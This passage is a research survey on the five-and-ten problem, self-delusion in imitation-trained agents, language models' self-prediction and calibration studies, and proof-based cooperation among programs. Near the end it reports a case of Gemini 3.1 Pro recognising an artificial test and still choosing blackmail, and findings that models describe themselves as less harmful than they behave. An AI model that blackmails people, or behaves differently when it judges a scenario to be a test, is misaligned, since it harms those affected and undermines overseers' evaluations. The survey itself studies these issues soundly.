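The delusion does no harm in a single choice between the boxes, since the model has no way to do better, but it does when the model has to learn over many rounds. A second example has five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 percent of the time and the others 25 percent. The expert knows which is best and plays it 60 percent of the time and each of the others 10 percent. The model has to imitate the expert without knowing which machine is best.

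Suppose the model plays machine 3 and loses. If it treats its choice as an intervention, Bayes' rule lowers its probability that machine 3 is the best from 20 percent to about 8 percent. If it treats its choice as evidence, the probability *rises* to 33 percent, because the expert is six times as likely to play a machine if that machine is the best, while a loss is only three times as likely if it isn't. Each loss on machine 3 therefore doubles the odds that it is the best, compared with any one of the others.

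Ortega and colleagues show three simulated runs of 20 rounds for each method. The model that treated its actions as evidence settled on a wrong machine in two of its runs. In one of them, it played machine 3 in 19 rounds and won only five times. The model that treated its actions as interventions came to favour the best machine in all three runs. An agent that never takes the ten lacks the observation that would correct it, whereas losses were among the deluded model's observations but were outweighed by false evidence from its own choices.

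The same thing can happen in text. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski et al., 2024) describes a language model that cannot determine who wrote a research paper and outputs the guess "Maxwell". People who name an author usually know who it is, so the model then treats the name as evidence that Maxwell wrote the paper and repeats the error in later text. The model's own words add little false evidence if the rest of the text already reveals most of what the experts knew.

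### Why recordings aren't enough for the repair

Treating an action as an intervention requires knowing what causes what. Suppose somebody puts the prize into whichever box the player picks. The recordings would look exactly the same as before, but opening box 1 would guarantee a prize, and the model's certainty would be justified.

Ortega and colleagues propose a training method that works when an expert is available. After the model acts, the expert, who knows the hidden facts, reveals what the right action would have been. Training makes the model more likely to predict the expert's action, but the model's own action stays in the sequence. Since the model chose its past actions without knowing the hidden facts, those actions carry no information about the facts, and the model learns not to use them as evidence.

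Recordings can't replace the expert. If the model's first action differs from the recorded one, the recording doesn't show what would have happened next. The designer could switch to a recording that starts with the model's action, but the hidden facts may have been different in that one, even if the data contained every possible sequence. *Shaking the foundations* leaves learning from recordings alone as an open problem.

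### A bold opening and a safe one

Predictor-policy incoherence can occur without any hidden facts. For example, in a two-step game with invented numbers, a player chooses between two openings. The safe opening gives a reward of 5. The bold opening gives 10 if the player follows it with the correct move, and nothing otherwise. Recorded players who opened boldly found the correct move 30 percent of the time, so their average reward was 0.3 × 10 = 3.

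A model trained on these records predicts the average payoff after each available move, and the designer has it play the move with the highest prediction. It predicts 5 for the safe opening and 3 for the bold one, so it plays the safe opening. If it had opened boldly, it would next have predicted 10 for the correct move and 0 for a wrong one, played the correct move, and earned 10.

The prediction of 3 is accurate for the recorded players, and a larger model or more records of the same kind would only make it more precise. It is wrong for the model itself, which would play the second move better than they did. The model takes the 5 because it uses other players' behaviour to forecast its own, whereas the proof-search agent took the five because of what it could prove about its own choice.

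In this game, the designer can fix the error without new data. The records already show that the correct second move yields 10, so the designer can work backwards and value the bold opening by its best follow-up instead of its average one. This requires planning ahead, which a model that only predicts and then acts doesn't do.

### Definition and theorem

Douglas and colleagues study models that a designer conditions on success. Each recorded game starts with a marker showing whether the player succeeded. To make the model play, the designer gives it the success marker and lets it continue the sequence.

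The main example is a three-round card game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. If the first card is a heart, the player wins half the time, whatever the later cards are. Any other sequence loses. The recorded players choose at random, so those who start with a diamond win a quarter of the time. Twice as many winners therefore started with a heart as with a diamond, so the conditioned model starts with a heart two times in three. Yet whenever it starts with a diamond, it plays two more and wins, because every winner who started with a diamond did the same.

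To define incoherence, let π(a|s) be the probability that a policy π takes action a in state s, and let R = 1 mean success. Conditioning on success produces a new policy:

G(π)(a|s) = P(a | s, R = 1), when the player follows π.

The incoherence of π is the total difference between the two policies over all states:

κ(π) = Σ D(G(π)(·|s) ‖ π(·|s)).

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another and is zero only if they are the same. Incoherence is therefore zero when conditioning on success changes nothing, and the player the model predicts is the same as the player it imitates.

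Retraining the model on its own successful games amounts to applying G again. Douglas and colleagues proved that if the original policy gives every action some probability in every state, repeated retraining converges to an optimal policy and the incoherence goes to zero. For a game with a single move, the policy after k rounds is

π_k(a) ∝ π_0(a) · P(R = 1 | a)^k,

so the best action gains on the others by a constant factor each time. In longer games, the last move improves first. Once the model plays the later moves well, the success rates of the opening moves reflect this, and the opening improves too.

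In the card game, the conditioned model starts with a diamond one time in three. It always wins after a diamond and wins half the time after a heart, so each round of retraining doubles the odds of a diamond. The probability of a diamond rises to 1/2, then 2/3, then 4/5. The theorem assumes a game of fixed length that ends in success or failure, and a model that learns its training data perfectly.

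### Two small experiments

Douglas and colleagues trained a small network on a padlock game to test whether retraining reduces auto-suggestive delusions. The padlock has 15 switches, and the player flips one per turn until the switches match a secret code. The first ten digits of the code were the same in every game, and the last five were random. The recorded experts knew the whole code, so whenever they flipped one of the last five switches, the flip was correct. A model playing alone has to guess these five digits, but it predicts that the lock will open as though it knew them.

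The researchers then retrained the model on its own games, marking a game as a failure if the lock hadn't opened. Their measure of delusion, the divergence between the model's predictions of success and the true probabilities, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, but the share of games in which it found the code hardly changed, rising from 16.3 to 17.1 percent. A network trained only on random play found the code in 0.05 percent of games, so the expert recordings were still useful.

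The second experiment used noughts and crosses against an opponent that moved at random. The researchers trained a network on all 255,168 possible games, conditioned it on winning, and retrained it twice on 10,000 of its own games. A win scored 1 and a draw 0.5. The table gives averages over four repetitions. Incoherence is the divergence between the model's moves with and without conditioning on winning.

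| Stage | Score, moving first | Score, moving second | Incoherence, first | Incoherence, second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 0.71 | 0.62 | 4.48 | 6.06 |
| Retrained once | 0.82 | 0.68 | 4.05 | 5.20 |
| Retrained twice | 0.83 | 0.68 | 4.63 | 5.68 |

The model played better after retraining, but its incoherence fell and then rose again, ending slightly above its starting value when the model moved first. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which guarantees a fall only in the limit, but it means the experiment doesn't show why the model improved. Training the model on its own games while conditioning on wins favours winning moves, which could raise its scores even if its forecasts of its own later moves had never hurt its play.

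### If the model never plays the bold opening

The theorem requires every action to have nonzero probability at the start. If an action has probability zero, it never appears in a successful game, and G leaves its probability at zero.

The model in the two-step illustration always plays the move with the highest prediction, so its own games all begin with the safe opening and yield 5. If the designer adds these games to the old records, the prediction for the bold opening stays at 3, a self-confirming estimate like those of the greedy learner. If the designer throws the old records away, the model has no data on the bold opening, and its prediction depends on how the network happens to generalise.

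Suppose the designer makes the model open boldly in one game out of 100, and it plays the correct second move each time and gets 10. If the old records contain 1,000 bold games with an average of 3, the average passes 5 after just over 400 new bold games, which takes about 40,000 games in all. If the designer has discarded the old records, one bold game is enough to bring the average above 5.

The retraining data also has to include what really happened after the model's actions. The padlock model improved because its new data recorded that the lock stayed shut. Ortega and colleagues consider the opposite case, in which a language model's text ends up among the web pages it learns from. Nothing in that text shows which guesses were wrong, so training on it only confirms the delusion.

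Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, study an idealised agent that predicts the total reward following each action and takes the action with the highest prediction. If the agent learns from another policy's history, it ends up choosing what would be best if that policy made all the later moves. They prove that unlimited data of this kind can leave the agent well short of the best possible result, even where some other agent could learn to act optimally from the same history. Their proof requires rewards that depend on at least two steps, as in the illustration.

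### Agents that predict their own actions

One way to avoid incoherence is to give the agent a model of itself. Self-AIXI, a theoretical agent from 2023, is a modification of AIXI, an idealised agent that plans using every computable hypothesis about its environment. Self-AIXI learns one model of its environment and another of its own behaviour. It simulates them together to predict what each action would lead to, given how it expects to act afterwards, and takes the action with the highest value.

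A correct self-model is hard to build because the agent's behaviour depends on the self-model. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) shows that such a model can exist if the agent has a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult it. The device avoids contradictions by sometimes answering at random. The paper also points out a gap in the original proof that Self-AIXI learns to act optimally. The proof assumed that the agent behaves reasonably in situations it never reaches, but nobody had shown this for any actual choice of models.

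Kim and Lee removed the assumption by adding exploration. If Self-AIXI explores at a small fixed rate, and its models include the truth about its environment and itself, its expected reward eventually stays within a small margin of the best possible. The margin depends on how often it explores. A guarantee this strong requires some randomness. According to an earlier theorem they cite, no deterministic agent can guarantee a margin below a quarter of the maximum reward across all the environments the theory covers.

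Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, built a small agent of this kind. Its network predicts actions, observations and rewards in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Before each move, the agent simulates 15 rounds ahead, then makes the actions that did well in simulation somewhat more likely. The later moves in each simulation come from the network's predictions, so they don't include this improvement until the network is retrained on the new games. Agents trained against a mixture of other learners and fixed strategies learned to cooperate, while those trained only against another learner ended up defecting.

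Weis and colleagues also analysed where this process can stabilise. Even if the network perfectly predicts everything that happens, its predictions for actions it never takes can be anything. To prove that its policy can be the best one by its own predictions, they set the predicted reward for every such action to the lowest possible value. A model could therefore predict 0 for the bold opening, always play the safe one, and never make a prediction that turns out false.

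### When the action really is evidence

An agent that treats its own actions as interventions avoids the delusion, but it can also lose a correct inference. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) develops a theory of agents that predict their own actions along with their observations and treat both as evidence. Such an agent infers that similar agents behave similarly, so it cooperates with an identical copy of itself in a prisoner's dilemma, as evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends, whereas an agent that treats its action as an intervention defects.

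The two-box and two-copy cases differ in what links the action to the hidden fact. The expert's choice reveals the prize's location because the expert knows it, and this link disappears when the model chooses instead. Two copies act alike because they run the same program, which is still true when one of them is choosing. So an agent should count its action as evidence only if the link also holds for its own choices, and it can't determine that from the recordings alone.

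An agent that treats its actions as evidence may have trouble learning even without a hidden expert. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a version of AIXI that predicts its actions and observations together, so its actions change how much weight it gives to each hypothesis about the environment. In one example, the environment returns the agent's last action, 0 or 1, as its reward. For some sequences of actions, the agent never becomes reliably confident of this rule, although it has held every time.

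However, an adversary chose these actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose them itself. The difficulty also disappears if the agent rescales its probabilities to add up to 1, which the standard version doesn't do. The agent then learns any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes.

### What this implies for language models

Developers already train language models on the models' own output, using human ratings or other feedback. Douglas and colleagues suggest that such training may make models more capable partly by reducing both errors. They also suggest that developers could deliberately leave the errors in. A model that underestimates how well it would carry out a long plan may avoid starting one, which could be useful if the plan is dangerous.

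They didn't test either idea on a large language model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports a related experiment in which language models moved around a simulated grid. When the models acted poorly, their internal states often still contained the information they needed for the task, and only a small fraction of their changes of action came from correcting a mistaken belief. A language model's poor choice is therefore weak evidence that it misjudged its own later moves, since it may instead have failed to use information it represented correctly.

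## Language models asked what they would do

A reasoning language model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. If it is asked to choose between two options, those steps may include estimates of each option's outcome and a prediction of which option it will choose. A spurious counterfactual could arise if the prediction influences the estimates.

This could happen when the model has to estimate a payoff, though it is unlikely with banknotes, since the model can read their value. Suppose a client offers the model two jobs. The routine job pays $5, and the model is sure to finish it. The hard job pays $10 if the work is correct and nothing otherwise. The model would succeed at it 80 percent of the time, so its expected value is $8. But the model first notes that it usually turns down hard jobs like this one. It infers that it is bad at them, estimates its chance of success at 40 percent,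 values the hard job at $4, and takes the routine job.

The model predicted that it would choose one option, lowered its estimate of the other because of that prediction, and then chose as predicted. The figure of 40 percent was never tested.

A model could write the same text for a different reason. It might choose the routine job because the client listed it first, then add that it would probably have failed at the hard one. In that case the model invented the low estimate afterwards to justify its choice, so the estimate had no effect on the decision.

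### How to tell the two apart

An experimenter can vary the choice that the model expects to make while keeping the pay and the descriptions of the jobs fixed. In half of the runs, the prompt tells the model that it will probably take the routine job, and in the other half, the hard one. The model states its chance of success at the hard job before it chooses. If the estimate is 80 percent in both halves, the expectation has no effect on it. If the estimate is 40 percent when the model expects to take the routine job and 80 percent when it expects to take the hard one, the expectation has changed the estimate.

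The experimenter still has to check whether the estimate affects the choice, for example by changing 40 percent to 80 percent in the model's written reasoning and letting it continue from there. A model that relies on the estimate should switch to the hard job, while a model that is only justifying a decision already made should still take the routine one.

The experiment also needs two controls. A model's habit of turning down hard jobs might be real evidence that it would fail at them, so the prompt should state the model's past success rate separately. Some runs should attribute the forecast to a different model, because any number or suggestion in a prompt can pull an estimate towards it.

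The studies below provide evidence about the separate steps of this test. None of them runs the whole test or tests language models for the five-and-ten pattern in any other way.

### Predicting its own choices

The first step requires a model to form some expectation about its own behaviour. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict, without writing out any reasoning, features of their answers to hypothetical prompts, such as an answer's second character or whether they would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. They then ran each prompt separately to check the predictions.

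Untrained models predicted their own behaviour about as accurately as always guessing the most common answer would. Binder and colleagues then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on kinds of question left out of the training. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6 to 49.4 percent. To test whether a model's predictions about itself drew on more than the records of its behaviour, they trained a second model on the same records. Llama 70B predicted itself 17 percentage points more accurately than GPT-4o predicted it, although GPT-4o was the more capable model. The training didn't help models predict longer outputs, such as stories, or coordinate with copies of themselves.

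Researchers disagree about what this advantage means. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) points out that two models may differ in their training data or in how they learn, which could make one better at predicting itself without any introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) accepts that models predict themselves better than they predict others, and attributes this to a model's access to the concepts it has learned. It adds that these results don't show explicit awareness of how the model processes information.

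Newer models do poorly on broader questions about themselves. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, on tendencies such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. When the models were given only a description of the situation, their forecasts had a correlation of 0.04 with their behaviour, which is almost no relationship. Showing them the exact test questions raised this to 0.24. But the same models' answers about "capable AI agents in general" predicted their behaviour just as well, at 0.28, and the average of what other models said about themselves predicted it better, at 0.35.

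Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the models have a theory of how AI assistants behave but little knowledge of their own tendencies. The larger models weren't detectably better at predicting their own behaviour. The main effect of asking about "you" rather than a generic agent was that models reported less harmful behaviour.

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) used a different measure and found a more favourable result. A model's explanations of its own behaviour helped observers predict that behaviour more than explanations from another model did, even a stronger one. Both results can be right, because explaining an answer differs from forecasting how often one will behave in a certain way.

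Two sets of experiments test models without asking them for reports. In a game from *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs* (Ackerman, 2025), a model sees a question it has answered before, but not its answer. It is told that the answer was wrong and asked for a different one. To do this reliably, the model has to work out what it would have said and avoid it. Recent models had modest success.

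In *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling* (2026), Ackerman tested 28 models on a text game in which characters move objects between containers. The player sometimes has to recognise that something may have changed while it was out of the room, and ask a teammate. Without written reasoning, no model did notably better than chance at this, although the newest ones could track what other characters knew. With written reasoning, several models matched the human players. Written reasoning may therefore let a model represent its own situation when it otherwise couldn't, which makes reasoning models more likely to produce spurious counterfactuals.

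A model's expectation about its own choice can distort its estimate of an option's outcome even when the expectation is wrong. But a model that often mispredicts its choices will sometimes take an option it expected to refuse, and if it sees the result, it can correct its estimate, much as an agent does by exploring.

Blandfort and Pawar trained four models to predict themselves, using records of each model's own behaviour, and found that the training also changed that behaviour. The trained models' forecasts therefore partly described how the models had behaved before training.

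### Predicting its own success

In the two-jobs example, the model misjudged its chance of success. Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested such forecasts in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* by offering models a series of nine programming contracts. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 if its program worked and lost $1 if it didn't. Declining earned nothing. The researchers chose the contracts so that each model could complete half of them. Before each decision, the model estimated its chance of success.

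Every model was overconfident, but some learned from failure. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its behavior and roughly broke even. Even the models that became more careful still overestimated their chances, although the results available to them showed that they had failed about half the time.

However, the models chose approximately rationally given their estimates. We would expect this if the estimates determined the choices, as they must in a spurious counterfactual. But it doesn't prove that they did, because a model that had already decided to decline might have stated a low probability to match that decision.

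The models were also overconfident on average, whereas the five-and-ten problem requires an agent to underestimate an option. An overconfident model accepts the contract and finds out that it was wrong, but a model that underestimated itself and declined got no feedback in this experiment on whether it would have succeeded. Models may still underestimate themselves on particular tasks, but the average overconfidence suggests that this isn't their usual mistake.

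Newer models still overestimate themselves. *Blind Spots* (2026) asked models, before they started command-line tasks, to estimate their chance of completing them. On the easier of two benchmarks, the average forecast exceeded the actual success rate by 13 percentage points for GLM-5.2, the best-calibrated model, and by 38 for Qwen3.5-9B, the worst. On the harder benchmark, the gaps were 15 and 41 points.

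In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues asked models to update their forecasts during long programming tasks. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Starting on an option seems to have made them rate it more highly, though the researchers didn't ask them to rate any alternative.

### Naming a change that would flip the answer

People can also ask a model what would have made it answer differently. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts a high risk of heart disease for a 60-year-old man with a blood pressure of 135. A doctor asks what would have to change, and the model replies that it would have predicted low risk if his blood pressure had been 110. The doctor can check this answer by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation.

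This differs from the counterfactual in the five-and-ten problem, where the facts stay the same and the agent imagines a different action. But both require the model to consider a choice it didn't make.

Mayne and colleagues used three small sets of cases, about incomes, house prices and heart disease. Each set had between 1,600 and 1,936 cases, covering every possible combination of a few features. They recorded a model's answer to every case, so they knew the smallest change that would flip any given answer. They then asked seven models to name a change that would flip an answer.

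When asked for any change that would work, the models nearly always found one, but it was usually far larger than necessary. To make a house seem worth more than $1.5 million, o3 chose the largest house in the data, with every feature at its maximum, 46 percent of the time. When asked for the *smallest* change that would work, the models usually gave one that was too small. On the income cases, the share of changes that flipped the answer fell from 97 to 36 percent. Averaged over all models and datasets, the models named the smallest effective change only 15 percent of the time.

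The reasoning models could measure the size of a change almost perfectly, so poor arithmetic doesn't explain their failures. Mayne and colleagues read 30 samples of written reasoning from a version of DeepSeek-R1 and found that it never tried to predict its own answer to the altered case. It wrote as if another system would make the prediction. Explicitly telling it to predict its own answer raised its success rate only from 21.4 to 23.3 percent.

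This is some evidence against spurious counterfactuals arising spontaneously. If a model doesn't use a forecast of its own behaviour even when the task calls for one, the forecast can't distort its decisions. But thirty samples from one older model can't settle the question, and the task gave the model no stake in the outcome.

Training can improve this ability. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) built a system that looks for odd behaviour in ordinary conversations and edits the prompts to find the cause. In one case, Gemma 3 misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 attempts when the function's parameters were named "max" and "min", but in only one of 30 when they were named "a" and "b". The researchers trained models to say whether such an edit would change their own behaviour, and the models became substantially better at it, including on prompts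 from a source not used in training. The researchers don't claim that the models do this by introspection.

### Sticking with an earlier answer

Mayne and colleagues tested the altered cases in a new conversation because *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?* (2025) had found that a model's answer to an altered problem depends heavily on whether its original answer is still in the conversation.

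Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues measured this effect directly in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025). They asked models, mainly Gemma 3 12B, which of two numbers was the latitude of a city. They then asked again, either showing or hiding the model's first answer. In some runs they added advice that supposedly came from another model.

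Showing the answer made the model much less likely to change it. The table gives the percentage of answers that changed in the main experiment and in two variations.

| Experiment | First answer hidden | First answer shown |
|---|---|---|
| Real cities | 32.5 | 13.1 |
| Invented cities, with all the facts in the prompt | 33.2 | 17.2 |
| Real cities, with the answer attributed to another model | 31.3 | 33.2 |

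Showing the model its first answer also changed its confidence. When the answer was hidden and there was no advice, the model's confidence in it was almost perfectly calibrated. When the answer was visible, the model's confidence was about 21 percentage points too high, although it had no new information about the city. The effect disappeared when the prompt said that the answer came from a different model (last row of the table). GPT-4o and o1-preview also changed their answers less when those answers were visible.

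Of these results, this one is closest to the second step of a spurious counterfactual, because the facts stay fixed, the model receives information about its own choice, and its estimates then shift in favour of that choice. Comparing this with the effect of another model's answer also provides one of the controls that the full test would need.

But Kumaran and colleagues studied a choice that the model had already made, whereas the five-and-ten problem concerns one it predicts it will make. They also measured confidence in two answers, exactly one of which was right, so the two confidences add up to 1 and one can rise only if the other falls. The payoffs of two jobs aren't linked in this way, and a model could raise its estimate of the routine job's payoff without lowering its estimate for the hard one.

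The main experiment also varied only whether the model saw its answer. A follow-up came closer to varying which answer it saw. The researchers asked which of two numbers was even, a question the model always got right, but replaced its first answer with the wrong one. The model rejected the planted answer 74.5 percent of the time. That average includes trials with misleading advice, so it doesn't measure the effect of the planted answer alone. Still, it shows that the model usually reconsidered the question, and that a belief about its own past choice had limited influence when the facts were plain.

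When advice contradicted the model's answer, the model changed its mind 39.2 percent of the time if it could see that answer and 85 percent of the time if it couldn't. In both conditions, the advice lowered its confidence at least twice as much as it should have. So if a model undervalued an option because it didn't expect to choose it, a user who questioned the estimate could probably get it to reconsider, which no one can do for an agent whose proof is valid.

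*Alleviating Choice Supportive Bias in LLM with Reasoning Dependency Generation* (2025), by Zhuang and colleagues, reports two forms of choice-supportive bias in language models. A model may misremember the options in a way that favours the one it chose, or it may judge neutral features more favourably when they belong to that option. The second form is closer to a distorted payoff, but again it appears after the model has chosen.

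### Reasoning written to fit a decision

If a model has made its decision before it starts to reason, a low estimate in its reasoning can't have caused that decision. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models that decide whether to call an external tool, such as a search engine. A simple classifier could predict this decision from a model's internal activity with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning.

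The researchers then altered that activity to push the model towards the other decision. This changed its decision in 7 to 79 percent of examples, depending on the model and the test. When the decision changed, the model often wrote reasoning that supported the new one. An experimenter who saw only the text would have thought that this reasoning had produced the decision.

However, an early signal doesn't always mean that the model has already decided. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports similar experiments, mostly on models without special training in reasoning. It suggests that the classifiers detect concepts that determine the answer, such as whether a sentence is plausible, rather than the answer itself. A model might likewise have rated both jobs before it starts writing, in which case its estimates would come before its choice, even though it would write them down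 afterward. In the one reasoning model the study included, changing the internal activity rarely changed the answer.

In other cases the decision seems to form late. *Why2Speak* (2026) examined a model that can abstain from acting. Three-quarters of the way through the reasoning, a classifier could predict the decision no better from the model's internal activity than from the text of the problem. Its score was between 0.64 and 0.68, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At the end of the reasoning, the score rose to 0.976. So whether the reasoning comes before or after the decision depends on the model and the task, and an experimenter would have to check each case.

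Looking inside a model may not be enough to tell whether an expectation lowers an estimate or a decision produces it. Karvonen and colleagues gave a strong model three tools for reading another model's internal activity and asked it to predict which prompt edits would change that model's behaviour. None of the tools helped. Their output usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but seldom described one as causing the other. One tool's output did so for only 0.6 percent of the edits that had an effect. Researchers will probably have to change the expectation or the decision and see whether the estimate changes.

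### Forecasts that make themselves true

A 2026 LessWrong post, *A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, argues that forecast and choice are much more closely linked than these experiments assume. On this view, a language model has no separate goal that its predictions serve. Its output is simply its prediction of which continuation best fits the situation. As developers give models tools and train them to act on their own, the models' outputs begin to affect the world, so a model that predicts the world well has to predict itself too.

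The post defines an action as a belief that becomes more likely to be true when the predictor holds it. "I grab that glass of water" is an action because I grab the glass whenever I believe I will. A goal is an outcome that the predictor considers probable and that depends on its actions. "I will be hydrated" is a goal. "The sun will rise" isn't, because it doesn't depend on what I do, and "I will freeze" isn't, because I don't expect it.

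These definitions produce the five-and-ten problem when the predictor chooses between the two bills. "I take the five" and "I take the ten" would each come true if the predictor believed it. A predictor that is confident it will take the five considers having ten dollars improbable, so by this definition having ten dollars isn't one of its goals. Nothing in the definitions favours the better belief. Similarly, the proof-search agent took the five if it found a proof that it would. But Löb's theorem guaranteed that such a proof existed, whereas a self-predictor could equally start out believing that it will take the ten.

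The post recognises a related gap in its definition. Someone who wins an Olympic medal probably didn't expect to when she began training, so the definition doesn't count winning as her goal during those years. The post proposes to fix this with a bias so strong that other beliefs adjust to fit it, including beliefs about diet and exercise. A self-predictor would need such a bias towards larger payoffs to take the ten reliably. The post suggests logical inductors as a starting point for the mathematics because they give some traders more influence than others. Garrabrant's pessimist used that kind of influence to keep an agent taking the five.

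The argument is conceptual, and the post says it still lacks a full mathematical model. Its main example is Gemini 3.1 Pro, which sometimes recognises that a scenario is an artificial test and behaves unethically anyway. In one case it noted that blackmail "perfectly fits the scenario". The post takes this as a sign that the model was completing the most coherent story rather than pursuing a stable preference. But a model might also behave this way because it believed nothing real was at stake.

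The results on self-prediction limit the argument but don't refute it. A model's probabilities for its next word are necessarily accurate, because the program picks the word from them. Blandfort and Pawar recorded poor forecasts of behaviour in other conversations, which a model can get wrong even though its next-word probabilities are accurate. A belief can make itself true only if it is present when the model acts, and a forecast from a separate conversation is not present then.

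## Language models facing predictors and programs that read them

When another player can read an agent's program, the agent's conclusions about itself can affect that player's move, and therefore the agent's payoff. In a program game, each player submits a computer program instead of a move. Each program receives the other's source code and returns "cooperate" or "defect". In the prisoner's dilemma used earlier, both players get 2 if they both cooperate and 1 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0.

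The simplest program that cooperates safely does so only if its opponent's code is identical to its own. This is fragile, because adding a comment to either program makes both defect. A program could simulate its opponent instead, but two such programs would simulate each other forever.

### Cooperation by proof

Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, studied a program that looks for a proof about its opponent:

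```
FairBot(X):
    if PA proves "X(FairBot) = cooperate":
        return cooperate
    return defect
```

If Peano arithmetic (PA) is sound, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, which is less obvious because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Slepnev, who had proposed an earlier version of the agent that takes the five, was the first to prove that they do.

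Let A be the sentence "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", and B the sentence "the second cooperates with the first".

1. If PA proves A, the second FairBot finds the proof and cooperates, so B is true. Likewise, if PA proves B, A is true.
2. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them, so both are true.
3. PA can follow this reasoning, so it proves "if 'A and B' is provable, then A and B".
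4. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B", and both programs cooperate.

The argument relies only on what each program does when it finds a proof. The two programs can therefore be written in different programming languages, and under certain conditions they can search for proofs in different formal systems.

Step 3 also leads Demski and Garrabrant's agent to take the five. In both cases, a program acts on a proof, and its action makes the proved statement true. But the FairBots' statement describes two moves they actually make. It contains no conditional about an action not taken, so no part of it is vacuously true.

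FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, earning 2 when it could have earned 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues therefore designed PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot searches for this second proof in a stronger theory, PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent, because PA alone can't prove that FairBot defects against that program. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that the program cooperates, but PA can't prove that no such proof exists without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and defects against the program that always cooperates.

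### Programs with limited searches

A program that has to finish can check only proofs up to some length k. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) asked what two FairBots with this limit would do if k were extremely large, and showed that they would cooperate. Most people expect both to defect, because they reason that neither program can make the first move and so both searches will run out. Critch reports that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists who heard the question without hints got it wrong at first, as Critch had.

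The programs cooperate once their limit k is large enough, by a version of Löb's theorem for statements with a parameter. Let p(k) be a statement about the number k. Suppose a theory proves, for every k, "if p(k) has a proof of at most f(k) characters, then p(k) is true". If f grows fast enough, the theory proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Here p(k) is the statement that a FairBot with limit k cooperates with its copy, and f(k) = k.

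Critch also proved a version for two different programs. They cooperate if each has a large enough limit and cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other does. The limits must also allow for the length of the opponent's code, since a proof about a long program may have to be long.

This theorem assumes that the theory can check its own proofs efficiently. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, proved that this assumption holds for one theory, an extension of PA. If a statement has a proof of length n, the theory can prove that fact in a number of symbols bounded by a degree-16 polynomial in n. This growth is still slow enough for the two FairBots to cooperate.

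### The same step can lead to defection

CupodBot reverses FairBot's default by cooperating unless it proves that its opponent defects. Two copies of CupodBot defect against each other, even though this rule sounds more generous than FairBot's. A proof that they defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists, and each gets 1 instead of 2. In each case, Löb's theorem leads to the action the program takes on finding a proof, which is cooperation for FairBot, defection for CupodBot, and taking the five for the agent whose fallback was the ten.

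Duclaux and colleagues solved, for their theory, the open problem of what FairBot and CupodBot do against each other. They swapped "cooperate" and "defect" throughout the programs and the proofs. Their theory treats the two moves symmetrically, so every swapped proof is still valid and has the same length. The swap turns each program into the other, so the two must make opposite moves. FairBot never cooperates with a defector, so it defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the limit on proof length.

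Another program in the paper fails in almost the same way as the agent that takes the five. It defects if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent defects", and otherwise cooperates. If it finds a proof, it defects, which makes "I cooperate" false and the conditional true whatever the opponent does. By the bounded version of Löb's theorem, the proof exists once the limit on the proof search is large enough, so the program defects against everyone. This theorem refutes an example in a 2022 paper by Critch and two colleagues, in which the program cooperates with an unconditional cooperator.

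The proof is spurious. The program happens to benefit from this mistake against an unconditional cooperator, getting 3. But FairBot defects in return, so both get 1, whereas a program that always cooperated would have received 2.

A related program cooperates if it can prove "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". Cooperating makes the "if" part true, so the opponent also cooperates if the theory is sound. Two copies of this program cooperate with each other. The previous program also reasons about what would follow from cooperating, but it does not then cooperate. The satisficer that takes the ten is safe for the same reason as the program that cooperates, because it takes the action its proof is about.

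### How much the programs need to know

The players in this research are short programs written by people, and none is a language model. However, agents built on Anthropic's Claude models wrote most of the proofs, about 159,000 lines in the proof-checking language Lean. The proofs settle 69 of the 78 possible pairings among twelve programs.

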